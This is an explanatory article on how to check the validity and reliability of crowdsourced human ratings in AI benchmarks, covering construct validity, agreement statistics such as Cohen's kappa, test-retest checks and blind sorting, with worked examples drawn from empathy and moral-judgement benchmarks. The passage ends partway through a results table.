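# Validity of crowdsourced ratings in AI benchmarks: construct, internal and generalisability checks

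## What crowd ratings do in a benchmark and how they can mislead

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks or questions, called items, and a rule for scoring how a system performs on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track their progress. Some items have answers that anyone can check, such as the result of a sum. Others have no answer key because the benchmark is about something like empathy or cultural values, so designers often use human judgement instead. They can buy these judgements from crowdworkers, who are paid to do short rating or labelling tasks through an online platform such as Prolific. A rating is one such judgement about one item, given as a label, a choice between options, or a point on a scale.

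Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. Human raters scored at least some of the answers in 13.0% of them, and a language model did so in 17.1%. These figures exclude benchmarks that used people only to vet the items or supply the answer key, so the share that relies on raters is probably a good deal higher than 13.0%.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the ways benchmark designers use ratings. It tests whether chatbots that give advice lean the same way people do. Its framework, STAR, starts from psychological questionnaires on four traits, including empathy. A typical questionnaire statement is "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes". The team turned each statement into general advice, then had a language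 model write short messages from imaginary users who cannot decide between two actions, one that fits the advice and one that goes against it. In the empathy items, one action is empathetic and the other detached. The model under test replies in its own words but is told to pick a side, and its score on an empathy item is the share of its replies that favour the empathetic action.

### Three jobs for a rating

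The first use of crowd ratings is to confirm that an item shows what its designers intended. In STAR, three raters saw each dilemma next to its statement and picked the action that would support the statement. They had to answer "not applicable" if the message contained no real choice or if the two actions did not point in opposite directions. The team kept an item only when all three raters confirmed the intended reading, which cut the set from 2,480 dilemmas to 2,262. These ratings do not show what the raters themselves would advise, because someone who thinks a needy friend should manage alone can still see that helping is the empathetic action.

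To supply the human answer, ten further raters read each dilemma, without the statement, and chose the action they thought preferable overall. In total, 550 people made about 23,000 of these choices. If seven of the ten prefer the empathetic action, the human rate for that item is 70%, and a model that recommends it in all 20 of its sampled replies is 30 percentage points away. The main findings are based on these gaps. Where the raters split evenly, many models were close to 50 points away, the largest gap possible, because they gave the same advice nearly every time. Where at least eight in ten raters agreed, some of the strongest models in the test still favoured the other action in 15–20% of cases. We can draw conclusions about the models from these results only if the human rates are sound.

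Researchers also use human ratings to check automated judges. Since the models in STAR answer in free text, another language model sorts each reply into one action, the other, or neither. Taubenfeld and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and the judge matched every label, though that result is still consistent with a true error rate of about 3%. Sorting replies into two opposed actions is fairly easy compared with grading how empathetic a reply sounds. For empathy, the designers' own labels are weaker evidence, because they know which reply they meant to be the warm one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a check with outside participants. For each question in a set of roughly 1,000, a language model wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with comparable practical content. People rated single replies for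 empathy from 1 to 5, and an automatic evaluator did better the more often it ranked the two replies in a pair the same way people did.

Disagreement among raters means different things depending on what they are asked. If three raters cannot agree which action is the empathetic one, the item is probably faulty. But ten raters may disagree about which action is better because people differ, even if the item works well.

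### Construct validity

A construct is the concept that a benchmark's designers want to measure, here empathy in advice. Construct validity is the degree to which ratings or scores reflect that concept and not something else.

Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. A user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. The obvious intended label for helping is "empathetic". But a model that habitually takes another person's perspective might take the user's and recommend sleep because the user is tired and has an exam the next day. The benchmark would then record concern for the user as detachment. To fix this, the team rewrote the questionnaire statements to specify whose perspective counts.

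The concept of construct validity emerged in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should establish about a psychological test before releasing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the concept in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Many tests can be checked against an outside criterion. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test wants to know whether the score predicts something useful at work. But a trait such as anxiety has no criterion that everyone accepts. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that is assumed to show in test performance, and they proposed using several kinds of evidence to support an interpretation of test scores.

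Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Such a test could be measuring either anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, anxiety looks like a better explanation than ambition. The same reasoning applies to the advice dilemmas. Empathy scores should correlate with other signs of empathy but not with, say, the politeness of the wording.

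Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who validates a test of rigidity against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who has called one easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. In that case, the ratings measure rigidity no better than the test does. A crowdworker's label, like the psychiatrist's rating, is a fallible measurement of the construct, and it needs its own evidence of validity before anyone uses it to certify an item. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity.

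### Internal validity and generalisability

A benchmark item has internal validity when nothing in it steers answers for reasons unrelated to the construct. Suppose the two options in the exam dilemma read "help your friend for an hour" and "ignore your friend and go to bed". Nearly everyone, including detached people, will choose the first because the second sounds rude. The wording therefore pushes the human answer close to 100% empathetic.

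This use of the term extends its original meaning, which was that an observed effect was due to the cause the experimenter had manipulated. Donald Campbell introduced internal validity in 1957 for the design of experiments, and Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called it the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. They listed rival causes that might produce the same effect, such as events between two measurements, participants growing tired, or a change of scorers. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, kept the original meaning, asking whether two things that vary together do so because one causes the other.

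Internal validity applies to a dilemma only by analogy, because a dilemma has no treatment group. The difference in empathy between the two options corresponds to the manipulated cause, the rater's choice to the effect, and the rude wording of one option to a rival cause. Under the definitions of Shadish and colleagues, the rude wording could equally be classed as a problem of construct validity, since the pair no longer represents only the contrast between empathy and detachment.

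Designers can check for this fault, but it is not easy to find. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether each of 300 two-option scenarios on cultural values fitted its topic, had neutral options and was realistic. Neutrality caused most of the disagreement. One person flagged 15 items as non-neutral, the other flagged none, and the model flagged 25. A majority vote passed 296 of the 300. Because one person never flagged an item as non-neutral, the vote could reject an item for that reason only if the other person and the model both flagged it, so the high pass rate is weaker evidence of neutral options than it looks.

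Generalisability is the degree to which a result holds for raters, items and settings other than those sampled. The idea comes from Campbell's external validity, which Campbell and Stanley described as the question of which populations, settings and variables an experimental effect extends to. In a benchmark, the result can be a plain percentage instead of an effect. In the STAR dilemmas, for example, 7,116 of the 7,670 empathy ratings came from raters in England or the United States. If people in another country thought it close to obligatory to help a friend before an exam, a human answer of 70% would be wrong for them, and a model that matched it would look well aligned but give advice they found cold. Raters from England, the US and everywhere else favoured the trait-matching action at the same rate, 42%. That is mildly reassuring, but the last group pools 554 ratings from all remaining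 nationalities, which is too coarse to reveal one country that differs.

Crowdworkers may also be unusual within their own country. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbot advice that used Prolific raters to check its scores, notes as a limitation that people who opt into longer rating tasks may not resemble the general public. Two raters scored each item, covering 191 of the 4,134 responses. Items are also a sample, from all the dilemmas someone might have written. Statisticians can split the variation in ratings into components to see whether raters or items contribute more.

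### Reliability, agreement and kappa

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable, even though its readings are wrong.

The most common evidence of reliability in benchmark papers is agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same item the same rating. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found that teams use agreement as their main sign of quality because reviewers expect it, often despite knowing that it is inadequate. They object that raters can agree because they misread the concept in the same way. Three people who all take "empathetic" to mean "does what the friend asks" will give the exam dilemma the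 same label, even if they rate it again a week later.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad ratings. The rater may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, or the item may contain too little information for anyone to decide. The answer may also depend on the rater's values, or the rater may be the wrong kind, such as a chatbot filling in a form intended for humans. Retraining helps raters who ignored the instructions, but it doesn't help when the item lacks the necessary facts.

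*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) shows that a measurement can be fairly reliable without being valid. The researchers gave 13 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models answered about as consistently as people do when the questions were reworded, though far less consistently when the order of the answer options was reversed. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks such as writing reference letters, and for sexism and racism the relationship was strong but in the wrong direction. Because the study tested models, it is not evidence about crowdworkers.

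The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases, although their ratings are entirely independent of each other. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

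kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 dilemmas by the action a chatbot recommended. Each rater labels 90 of them "empathetic", and they give the same label to 90 of the 100.

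| | Rater B: empathetic | Rater B: detached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: empathetic | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: detached | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both raters would say "empathetic" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and "detached" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The 90% agreement was misleadingly high because, as the table shows, rater B agreed on only five of the ten replies that rater A called detached. If each rater had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 90% of the items, expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

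The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Almost all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. With the same 88% agreement spread evenly over "yes" and "no", kappa was 0.77. Item checks are especially prone to this problem, because designers write items that they expect to pass, and raters who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. That is one reason to include some items that ought to fail.

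*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises two criticisms of kappa. First, two competent raters may both say "empathetic" 90% of the time because 90% of the replies really are empathetic, but kappa treats the agreement expected from those rates as chance. Second, kappa's correction for chance assumes that raters always guess, which is not how people rate. It seems safest to report percent agreement, kappa and the full table together. None of them measures validity, since raters who share a misunderstanding can reach a kappa of 1.

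The meaning of construct validity is itself disputed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) contrasts accounts that ground it in a construct's relations to other constructs, in the evidence for a particular use of the scores, or in a real attribute that causes the scores. Designers also have more practical disagreements about whether high agreement among raters is ever enough, whether a benchmark should include an item that nearly everyone answers the same way, how to count people who abstain or choose the midpoint, how many raters are needed and from where, and whether a language model could do the rating instead.

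## Three views of what makes ratings good enough

Researchers judge ratings by different standards. Some check whether raters agree, and others want evidence that the ratings measure the intended concept. A third group doubts that a contested item has one right label and would keep the whole spread of answers. Benchmarks often mix these standards. For example, STAR required raters to be unanimous when it checked its advice dilemmas, but kept even an equal split when it recorded which action people preferred.

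### Agreement

The consistency of human judgements "determines the validity of datasets and evaluations", according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics. The reasoning is that if several people rate an item separately and give it the same label, the most likely explanation is that they all noticed the same thing in it.

Some useful arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose every item has two possible labels, and each rater picks the right one 70% of the time, making mistakes independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the items. A designer who sees 58% agreement can work backwards to an accuracy of 70% without knowing any of the correct answers. A majority vote is also more accurate than any one rater, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. It is right 78% of the time with three raters and 92% of the time with eleven.

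Some raters are more reliable than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. Later versions also account for each item's difficulty.

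Agreement is also easy to calculate. Harvey and colleagues point out that a team can do so whenever two people have labelled the same items, whether or not anyone knows the right answers. It is less clear how to use the result. One publication in their review counted 22 agreement statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent, and there is no accepted threshold for a good score.

The main objection is that raters can share a misreading of the question and do worse than chance, which the arithmetic above cannot detect. Raters who are right only 30% of the time also agree on 58% of the items, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 gives the same total. Voting then lowers accuracy further, to 22% with three raters and 8% with eleven. Weighting raters by reliability doesn't help either, because the few who understood the question look unreliable.

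In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), the raters were language models from three families, which diagnosed what school students were struggling with in maths tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with each other more than with the human consensus, and their errors ran in the same direction. Those errors were judged against the human consensus, which could itself reflect a shared misreading. The study is good evidence that raters with something in common can converge on the wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how often crowdworkers do so.

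Crowdworkers share an interest in being paid. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on dataset labelling, describes workers who suppress their own judgement and guess what the requester wants because they fear losing their pay. Ratings made this way are not independent, even when the workers never see each other's answers.

A team can also make its ratings agree more but capture less of what it set out to measure. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The transcripts had so many interruptions that raters could not agree whether to count one exchange once or three times. The team switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement, but three references to a woman's sexual behaviour then counted as one. The researcher thought this was a real loss, because hearing the same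 thing five times is likely to affect a listener more than hearing it once.

Defenders of agreement can reply that they never meant it to be the only check. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a distinction by Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook is a standard source on the subject, between three kinds of reliability: whether a rater is stable over time, whether other raters reproduce the result, and whether the ratings match a given standard. Agreement between raters covers only reproducibility. To check against a standard, a team can mix in some items whose answers experts have already settled. This should reveal a shared misreading, but only if those items include the kind of case that people misread, and the easiest items to settle in advance are probably the ones that nobody gets wrong.

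### Measurement

Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling data is a form of measurement and that researchers should treat it as one. They borrow a four-stage process from the social sciences. To measure empathy in advice, a team would first define empathy, for instance as taking the perspective of the person a decision affects. It would then turn the definition into an instrument by choosing the question, instructions, answer options and raters. Next, it would apply the instrument to the items. Finally, it would check whether the results are repeatable and whether they capture empathy as defined.

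An advantage of this approach is that it leads a team to look for the cause of a bad rating. The table lists the remedies Harvey and colleagues suggest for their five sources of bad ratings, with invented examples.

| Source | What has gone wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater picks the action they would take themselves, not the empathetic one | Retrain raters, give feedback or remove raters |
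| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Nothing says whether empathy towards the user counts, or only towards the friend | Improve the instructions or redefine the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | The message never mentions what the friend needs | Process the data again or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs | Raters differ over how much people owe their friends | Improve the instructions or redefine the categories |
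| Annotator identity | The rater does not belong to the intended group | A chatbot fills in a form meant for people | Remove the rater |

The wrong remedy for low agreement can harm workers. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated every low-agreement label as a worker's error, rejected large numbers of workers and did not pay them. Low agreement across a whole task more likely means that the instructions are ambiguous or the items are impossible to label, and new workers would have the same trouble. A team can separate those two causes by letting raters say that an item cannot be labelled. It can separate ambiguity from subjectivity by asking the same people again later.

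Instructing raters to set their own values aside is a debatable remedy for subjectivity, because it would defeat the purpose when designers want to know which action people prefer.

### Evidence that ratings measure the concept

Measurement theory divides evidence for validity into several kinds. The least demanding is face validity, which requires only that the ratings look right. For example, a designer might read 50 replies that raters called empathetic and notice that many are merely polite. Eight of the ten researchers interviewed made checks like this informally and did not publish the results.

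Content validity means that the ratings and items cover the whole concept. If the instructions for rating empathy mention only warm language, they leave out whether the reply shows any understanding of the other person's situation. Items can also stray outside the concept. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of harmful stereotypes that includes the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and has a mostly Muslim population. Both parts are true, so a model that favours the sentence has not shown a harmful stereotype. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by asking people who knew the relevant theories to rate the labels for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory.

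Ratings have convergent validity when they correlate with other valid ratings of related concepts. For example, crowdworkers should give higher empathy scores to replies that trained counsellors judge to take the other person's perspective. This is often hard to test because the definitions behind existing datasets are missing or do not match. Harvey and colleagues mention a review of negation datasets, a third of which had no labelling guidelines.

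Discriminant validity is the opposite check, that ratings do not correlate too closely with things they should be unrelated to. For example, it would be a bad sign if a reply's length predicted its empathy score almost perfectly. In a real case, researchers found that they could predict which crowdworker had written an example for a test of language understanding, so the data also captured individual workers' habits.

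Ratings have predictive validity if they predict what they ought to, so a team has to choose the right thing to predict. In another study that Harvey and colleagues describe, workers labelled the emotions on people's faces at particular moments in a video. The practitioners then judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could tell if someone was generally sad. A model might do this even if many of the labels for individual moments were wrong.

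Benchmark designers do not collect this evidence consistently. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. The review also found that 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. The 53.4% reported as presenting some evidence of construct validity may be an overestimate, since an argument that the design better captured what users want could count. All these percentages are somewhat imprecise because they rest on the reviewers' own ratings. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement after correcting for chance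 was 0.524.

The measurement view runs into serious difficulty when people disagree about the definition. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) distinguish disagreement about a concept from disagreement about the instrument that measures it. Two designers who both define empathy as perspective-taking can still argue about whether a two-option dilemma captures it. But if one of them thinks empathy means sharing another person's feelings, no improvement to the dilemma will satisfy both. Some concepts, such as justice, may be essentially contested, meaning people broadly understand why the concept matters but keep disagreeing about what it looks like.

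Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate how well defined eight standard tasks were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Machine translation averaged 5.26. Natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, averaged 3.93, with individual scores from 2 to 6. Respondents also thought better of the benchmarks for tasks they considered well defined. The sample was small and mostly academic, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have mixed up the questions about tasks and benchmarks. If specialists disagree this much about inference, though, crowdworkers are unlikely to share a definition of empathy unless someone gives them one.

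The reply is that a stated definition at least makes the disagreement visible. Liu and colleagues ask designers to describe and justify each design choice, from a benchmark's intended use to its scoring, and to support the justification with evidence. A reader who prefers another definition of empathy can then see that the ratings measure something different, though this won't settle what empathy really is.

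### Three accounts of validity and what they ask of ratings

Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity as a basis for testing language models, and a set of crowd ratings would have to meet a different requirement under each.

The causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the scores. The natural test for empathy ratings would be to rewrite replies to show more or less understanding of the other person, keep the length, politeness and practical advice the same, and see whether the ratings change. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, and that research into models' internal workings has so far mostly explained much narrower behaviour. The objection seems weaker for ratings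 of text, because readers can observe whether a reply mentions the friend's worries, whatever is going on inside the model that wrote it.

On the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores, so the same ratings could be good enough for one purpose and not another. Three quick judgements per item may justify discarding the most confusing dilemmas, but they would be weak support for announcing that a chatbot lacks empathy, especially if a company might withdraw it as a result. Freiesleben criticises the account for covering so much, including the ethical consequences of using a score, that it gives little guidance on what validity is.

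Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, Cronbach and Meehl's idea that a concept gets its meaning from a network of relations with other concepts. A team would write down its expectations before collecting ratings, for instance that empathy scores rise with perspective-taking, rise a little with warmth and do not depend on spelling. Then it would check whether the ratings match those expectations.

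Borsboom answers that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure will produce regular correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. When the ratings do not fit, either the ratings or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design methods are still immature.

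Networks in psychology also tend to be small because one person can take only so many tests. Freiesleben notes that language models do not have this limit. Crowdworkers do, but designers can partly get around it because the scores describe the replies rather than the raters, so different groups can rate the same replies for empathy, warmth and usefulness. The views are also less opposed than they sound. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical concepts usually need a network behind them, and the kind of experiment the causal view calls for would strengthen any network.

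### Disagreement as information

Some questions may have no single right answer, such as whether a joke is offensive or whether to help a friend the night before an exam. Researchers call it human label variation when people label the same item differently for valid reasons. If ratings vary in this way, a majority vote discards some people's valid answers rather than noise.

Munir and colleagues make the most forceful case for this view. They argue that designers produce "ground truth" when they decide whom to recruit, what to pay and how to combine the answers. A majority vote tends to favour whichever group is largest among the raters. If one person in five finds a reply cold, a random panel of five will have a majority who find it cold only about 6% of the time, so that reaction will rarely become the label. Munir and colleagues also describe a system that lets designers choose the make-up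 of a simulated jury. Changing the jury altered 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

The choice between scoring against the majority label and scoring against the distribution of ratings can change a model's score a great deal. If six of ten raters would help the friend and four would sleep, a model that always recommends helping is 100% correct against the majority label, but 40 percentage points above the human rate of helping.

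Valid disagreement may also be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. The rest may not all reflect differences in values, since the paper also counts ambiguity in the task as valid variation.

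The view is most vulnerable here. If the instructions never say whose perspective matters when rating empathy, half the raters may consider the friend's and half the user's. The even split then reflects a gap in the instructions, and a designer who publishes it as human diversity is excusing poor work. To defend the view, its supporters need some way to distinguish real differences between raters from those caused by unclear instructions.

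### Asking the same person twice

The usual proposal is a test-retest check, in which the same person rates the same item again after a delay. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) interprets the results by comparing agreement between raters with each rater's own consistency. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different and stable views. If they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. If raters agree with each other and repeat their own answers, the item is straightforward. Raters should rarely agree with each other in both rounds while changing their own answers, and when they do, it suggests either a systematic error or a change in public attitudes between the rounds.

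Few researchers make this check. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 publications that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000 on language technology. They then tried it with Prolific crowdworkers on 50 items from each of four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, natural language inference, and deciding whether a word refers to something. They chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

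Two people gave different labels in 33.3% of comparisons, and one person labelling the same item twice gave different labels in 25.8%. So about three-quarters of the disagreement between people on these items is what we would expect from asking one person twice. Stable differences in opinion account for the rest, about 7.5 percentage points. The researchers picked these items for being contentious, so the share could be quite different for other items.

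The experiment did not confirm that the check separates subjective items from ambiguous ones. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these labels had no significant relation to how consistent the raters had been. The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.02 on one task and no higher than 0.47 on any. It's possible that the check works but the researchers' labels were too poor to show it. Offensive language, which most people would expect to be a matter of opinion, produced more agreement than natural language inference.

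*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives a clearer case of stable disagreement. People rated the similarity of paired chatbot replies on a five-point scale, and their agreement about similarity in meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.329. But when raters saw some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the two replies in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that raters had their own steady ideas of what counts as similar meaning. The test is lenient, though, because one point is a large step on a five-point scale.

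Raters may also improve between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored a set of texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Their initial scores were at most weakly related, partly because the set deliberately included texts on which they had been far apart. The second time, their scores correlated 0.678 with each other, which was higher than the 0.579 between each rater's first and second scores. The raters had moved towards a common standard, but their inconsistency between rounds, viewed alone, might have been blamed on the texts.

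If the delay between repeated ratings is too short, people remember their answers, and two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that consistency fell as the delay grew. Collecting repeated ratings also takes time and money. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* adds that repeating a task can itself make raters careless or tired, which would make a good item look ambiguous.

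A more informative version asks raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues used two rounds to separate errors from valid variation in natural language inference. Four raters labelled 500 items and explained each label. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If a rater rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they still accept it but other raters chose a different label, the disagreement looks more like a real difference in interpretation.

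Chew and colleagues used this dataset to estimate where disagreement comes from. In their model, a rater's label depends on the item's difficulty and what it means to people in general, the rater's stable reading of it and general habits, and passing influences such as tiredness. To see whether the task had one shared truth or several, they looked at what affected the chance that one rater would accept another's label. If some items confuse everybody, most of the variation should lie between items. If people read items in different but coherent ways, more of it should lie between raters, and certain pairs of raters should accept each other's labels unusually often.

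Raters accepted about 90% of the labels they judged. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairs of people and 0.02 between the people who had written the labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one, but the evidence looks more mixed. Differences between judges may only mean that some are stricter. The pair effect, which is the most direct sign of shared interpretations, was about a quarter of the size of the item effect, and there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues warn that two people can agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, so this pattern is evidence for several valid readings but not proof.

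If the result suggests that a task has one shared truth, they advise spending the money on clearer items and instructions. If it suggests several, they advise designers to collect repeated ratings and information about the raters, and to keep the distribution of ratings.

### Where the advice differs

Suppose ten crowdworkers label 200 chatbot replies as empathetic or detached. Supporters of the three views would respond differently to three patterns in the ratings.

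| Pattern in the ratings | Agreement | Measurement | Disagreement as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters call a reply empathetic and four call it detached | Take the majority label, add raters or drop the reply | Find out why they split before changing anything | Record 60% and compare models with that figure |
| All ten call a reply empathetic | Accept the label | Check it against the definition and other evidence of empathy | Accept it if the ten represent the people who matter |
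| One rater often dissents, always in the same direction | Give that rater less weight or none | Check whether the rater understood the instructions | Keep the ratings and look for others who answer the same way |

The reply that all the raters agreed on is the easiest to overlook because nothing in its ratings suggests a problem. Only someone who takes the measurement view would routinely spend more money on it.

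How best to handle the split reply depends on whether the designers asked raters to apply a definition or state a preference. If they asked for preferences, 60% may be the correct answer, and a majority vote would discard it.

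## Do raters separate the intended categories?

If a benchmark scores empathy and politeness separately, its designers need to show that other people can tell the two apart. They can test this, known as discriminant validity, by hiding the labels and asking raters to sort the items or to score each item on every concept. They can also include some wrongly labelled items and check whether raters object.

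### Blind sorting

For a blind sort, designers write a short description of each category, shuffle the items and remove anything that gives away the intended labels. Raters then choose the description that best fits each item. The designers count these choices in a confusion matrix, with a row for each intended category and a column for each chosen category.

Suppose ten raters sort ten chatbot replies written to be empathetic (category A) and ten written to be merely polite (category B).

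| Intended label | Raters chose A | Raters chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: empathetic | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| B: polite | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The raters were right in 148 of 200 ratings (74%), with 82% accuracy on the empathetic replies and 66% on the polite ones. The 82% overstates how well they recognised empathetic replies, because they chose "empathetic" 116 times when it was the right answer only 100 times. A rater who chose it every time would score 100% on the empathetic replies and 0% on the polite ones.

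Of the 116 times that raters chose "empathetic", 34 were for polite replies, so a designer who used these ratings to pick out empathetic replies would be wrong 29% of the time. Lucky guesses count as correct, so raters who recognised the category in 48% of cases and guessed in the rest would also score 74%.

Counting the errors for each item can help identify their cause. If most of the 34 errors come from three or four replies that nearly everyone misread, the designers can rewrite those replies. If every polite reply misled three or four raters, the category description is probably unclear, or people don't make the distinction the designers had in mind. Adding "both" and "neither" as options also helps, because a forced choice hides when raters think a reply is equally polite and empathetic.

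*When Empathy Misses the Goal* reports a sorting test with real crowdworkers. Its benchmark tests whether chatbots comfort users instead of giving the help they asked for. The 230 scenarios fall into four categories, depending on whether the user is distressed and whether a hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, rules out the obvious answer. Two Prolific workers who had never seen these categories matched 191 items to four plain-language descriptions. They chose the intended description 96% of the time for distress alone, 90% for a hard fact alone, 87% for both and 73% for neither, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The overall rate of about 87% again obscures a weaker result in one category, here the scenarios with neither feature.

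These figures are only the diagonal of a confusion matrix, so they don't show which wrong answers the workers chose. The question may have contributed to the errors. The paper describes it in one place as choosing what the user mainly needs, and in another as choosing the failure that best describes the reply. For scenarios with neither feature, the intended description was about comfort replacing substance, which happened in only 0.7% of that family's replies across the benchmark. The workers may have rejected that description because it did not fit the reply they saw.

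The benchmark's two designers also scored all 4,134 replies, but their scores can't show whether other people would recognise the intended categories without being told them, because the manual tells raters to check a scenario's family before scoring. That instruction makes sense for scoring, since a purely comforting reply suits someone who wants to vent but not someone about to miss a deadline.

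### Scoring every item on every concept

Sorting makes raters choose one category even when an item belongs partly to two. Raters can instead score how strongly each concept applies to the item. A good item then scores high on its intended concept and low on the others.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) investigates whether language models have internal machinery specifically for moral judgement. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words at most, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at a playground. The difference is moral in some pairs and concerns prudence (the person's own interests), etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence in others. A last group describes things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. If people saw the etiquette pairs as moral too, the researchers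 could not use them for comparison.

Five raters judged 242 pairs. The researchers asked them to work alone and without an AI assistant, and did not tell them the study's hypotheses or that the pairs formed groups. For each pair, the raters chose the better version, said how much worse the other was, and said whether the pair involved a judgement of someone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each of the five standards, and could give several standards a high score.

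The moral pairs that passed the researchers' checks averaged 2.8 on the moral standard and no more than 0.2 on any other. The table gives the results for the other four standards. The last column shows the number of pairs for which at least four raters scored the intended standard highest and gave it at least a 2.

| Intended standard | Pairs kept | Mean rating on own standard | Mean moral rating | Standard confirmed |
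|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | 37 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 15 |
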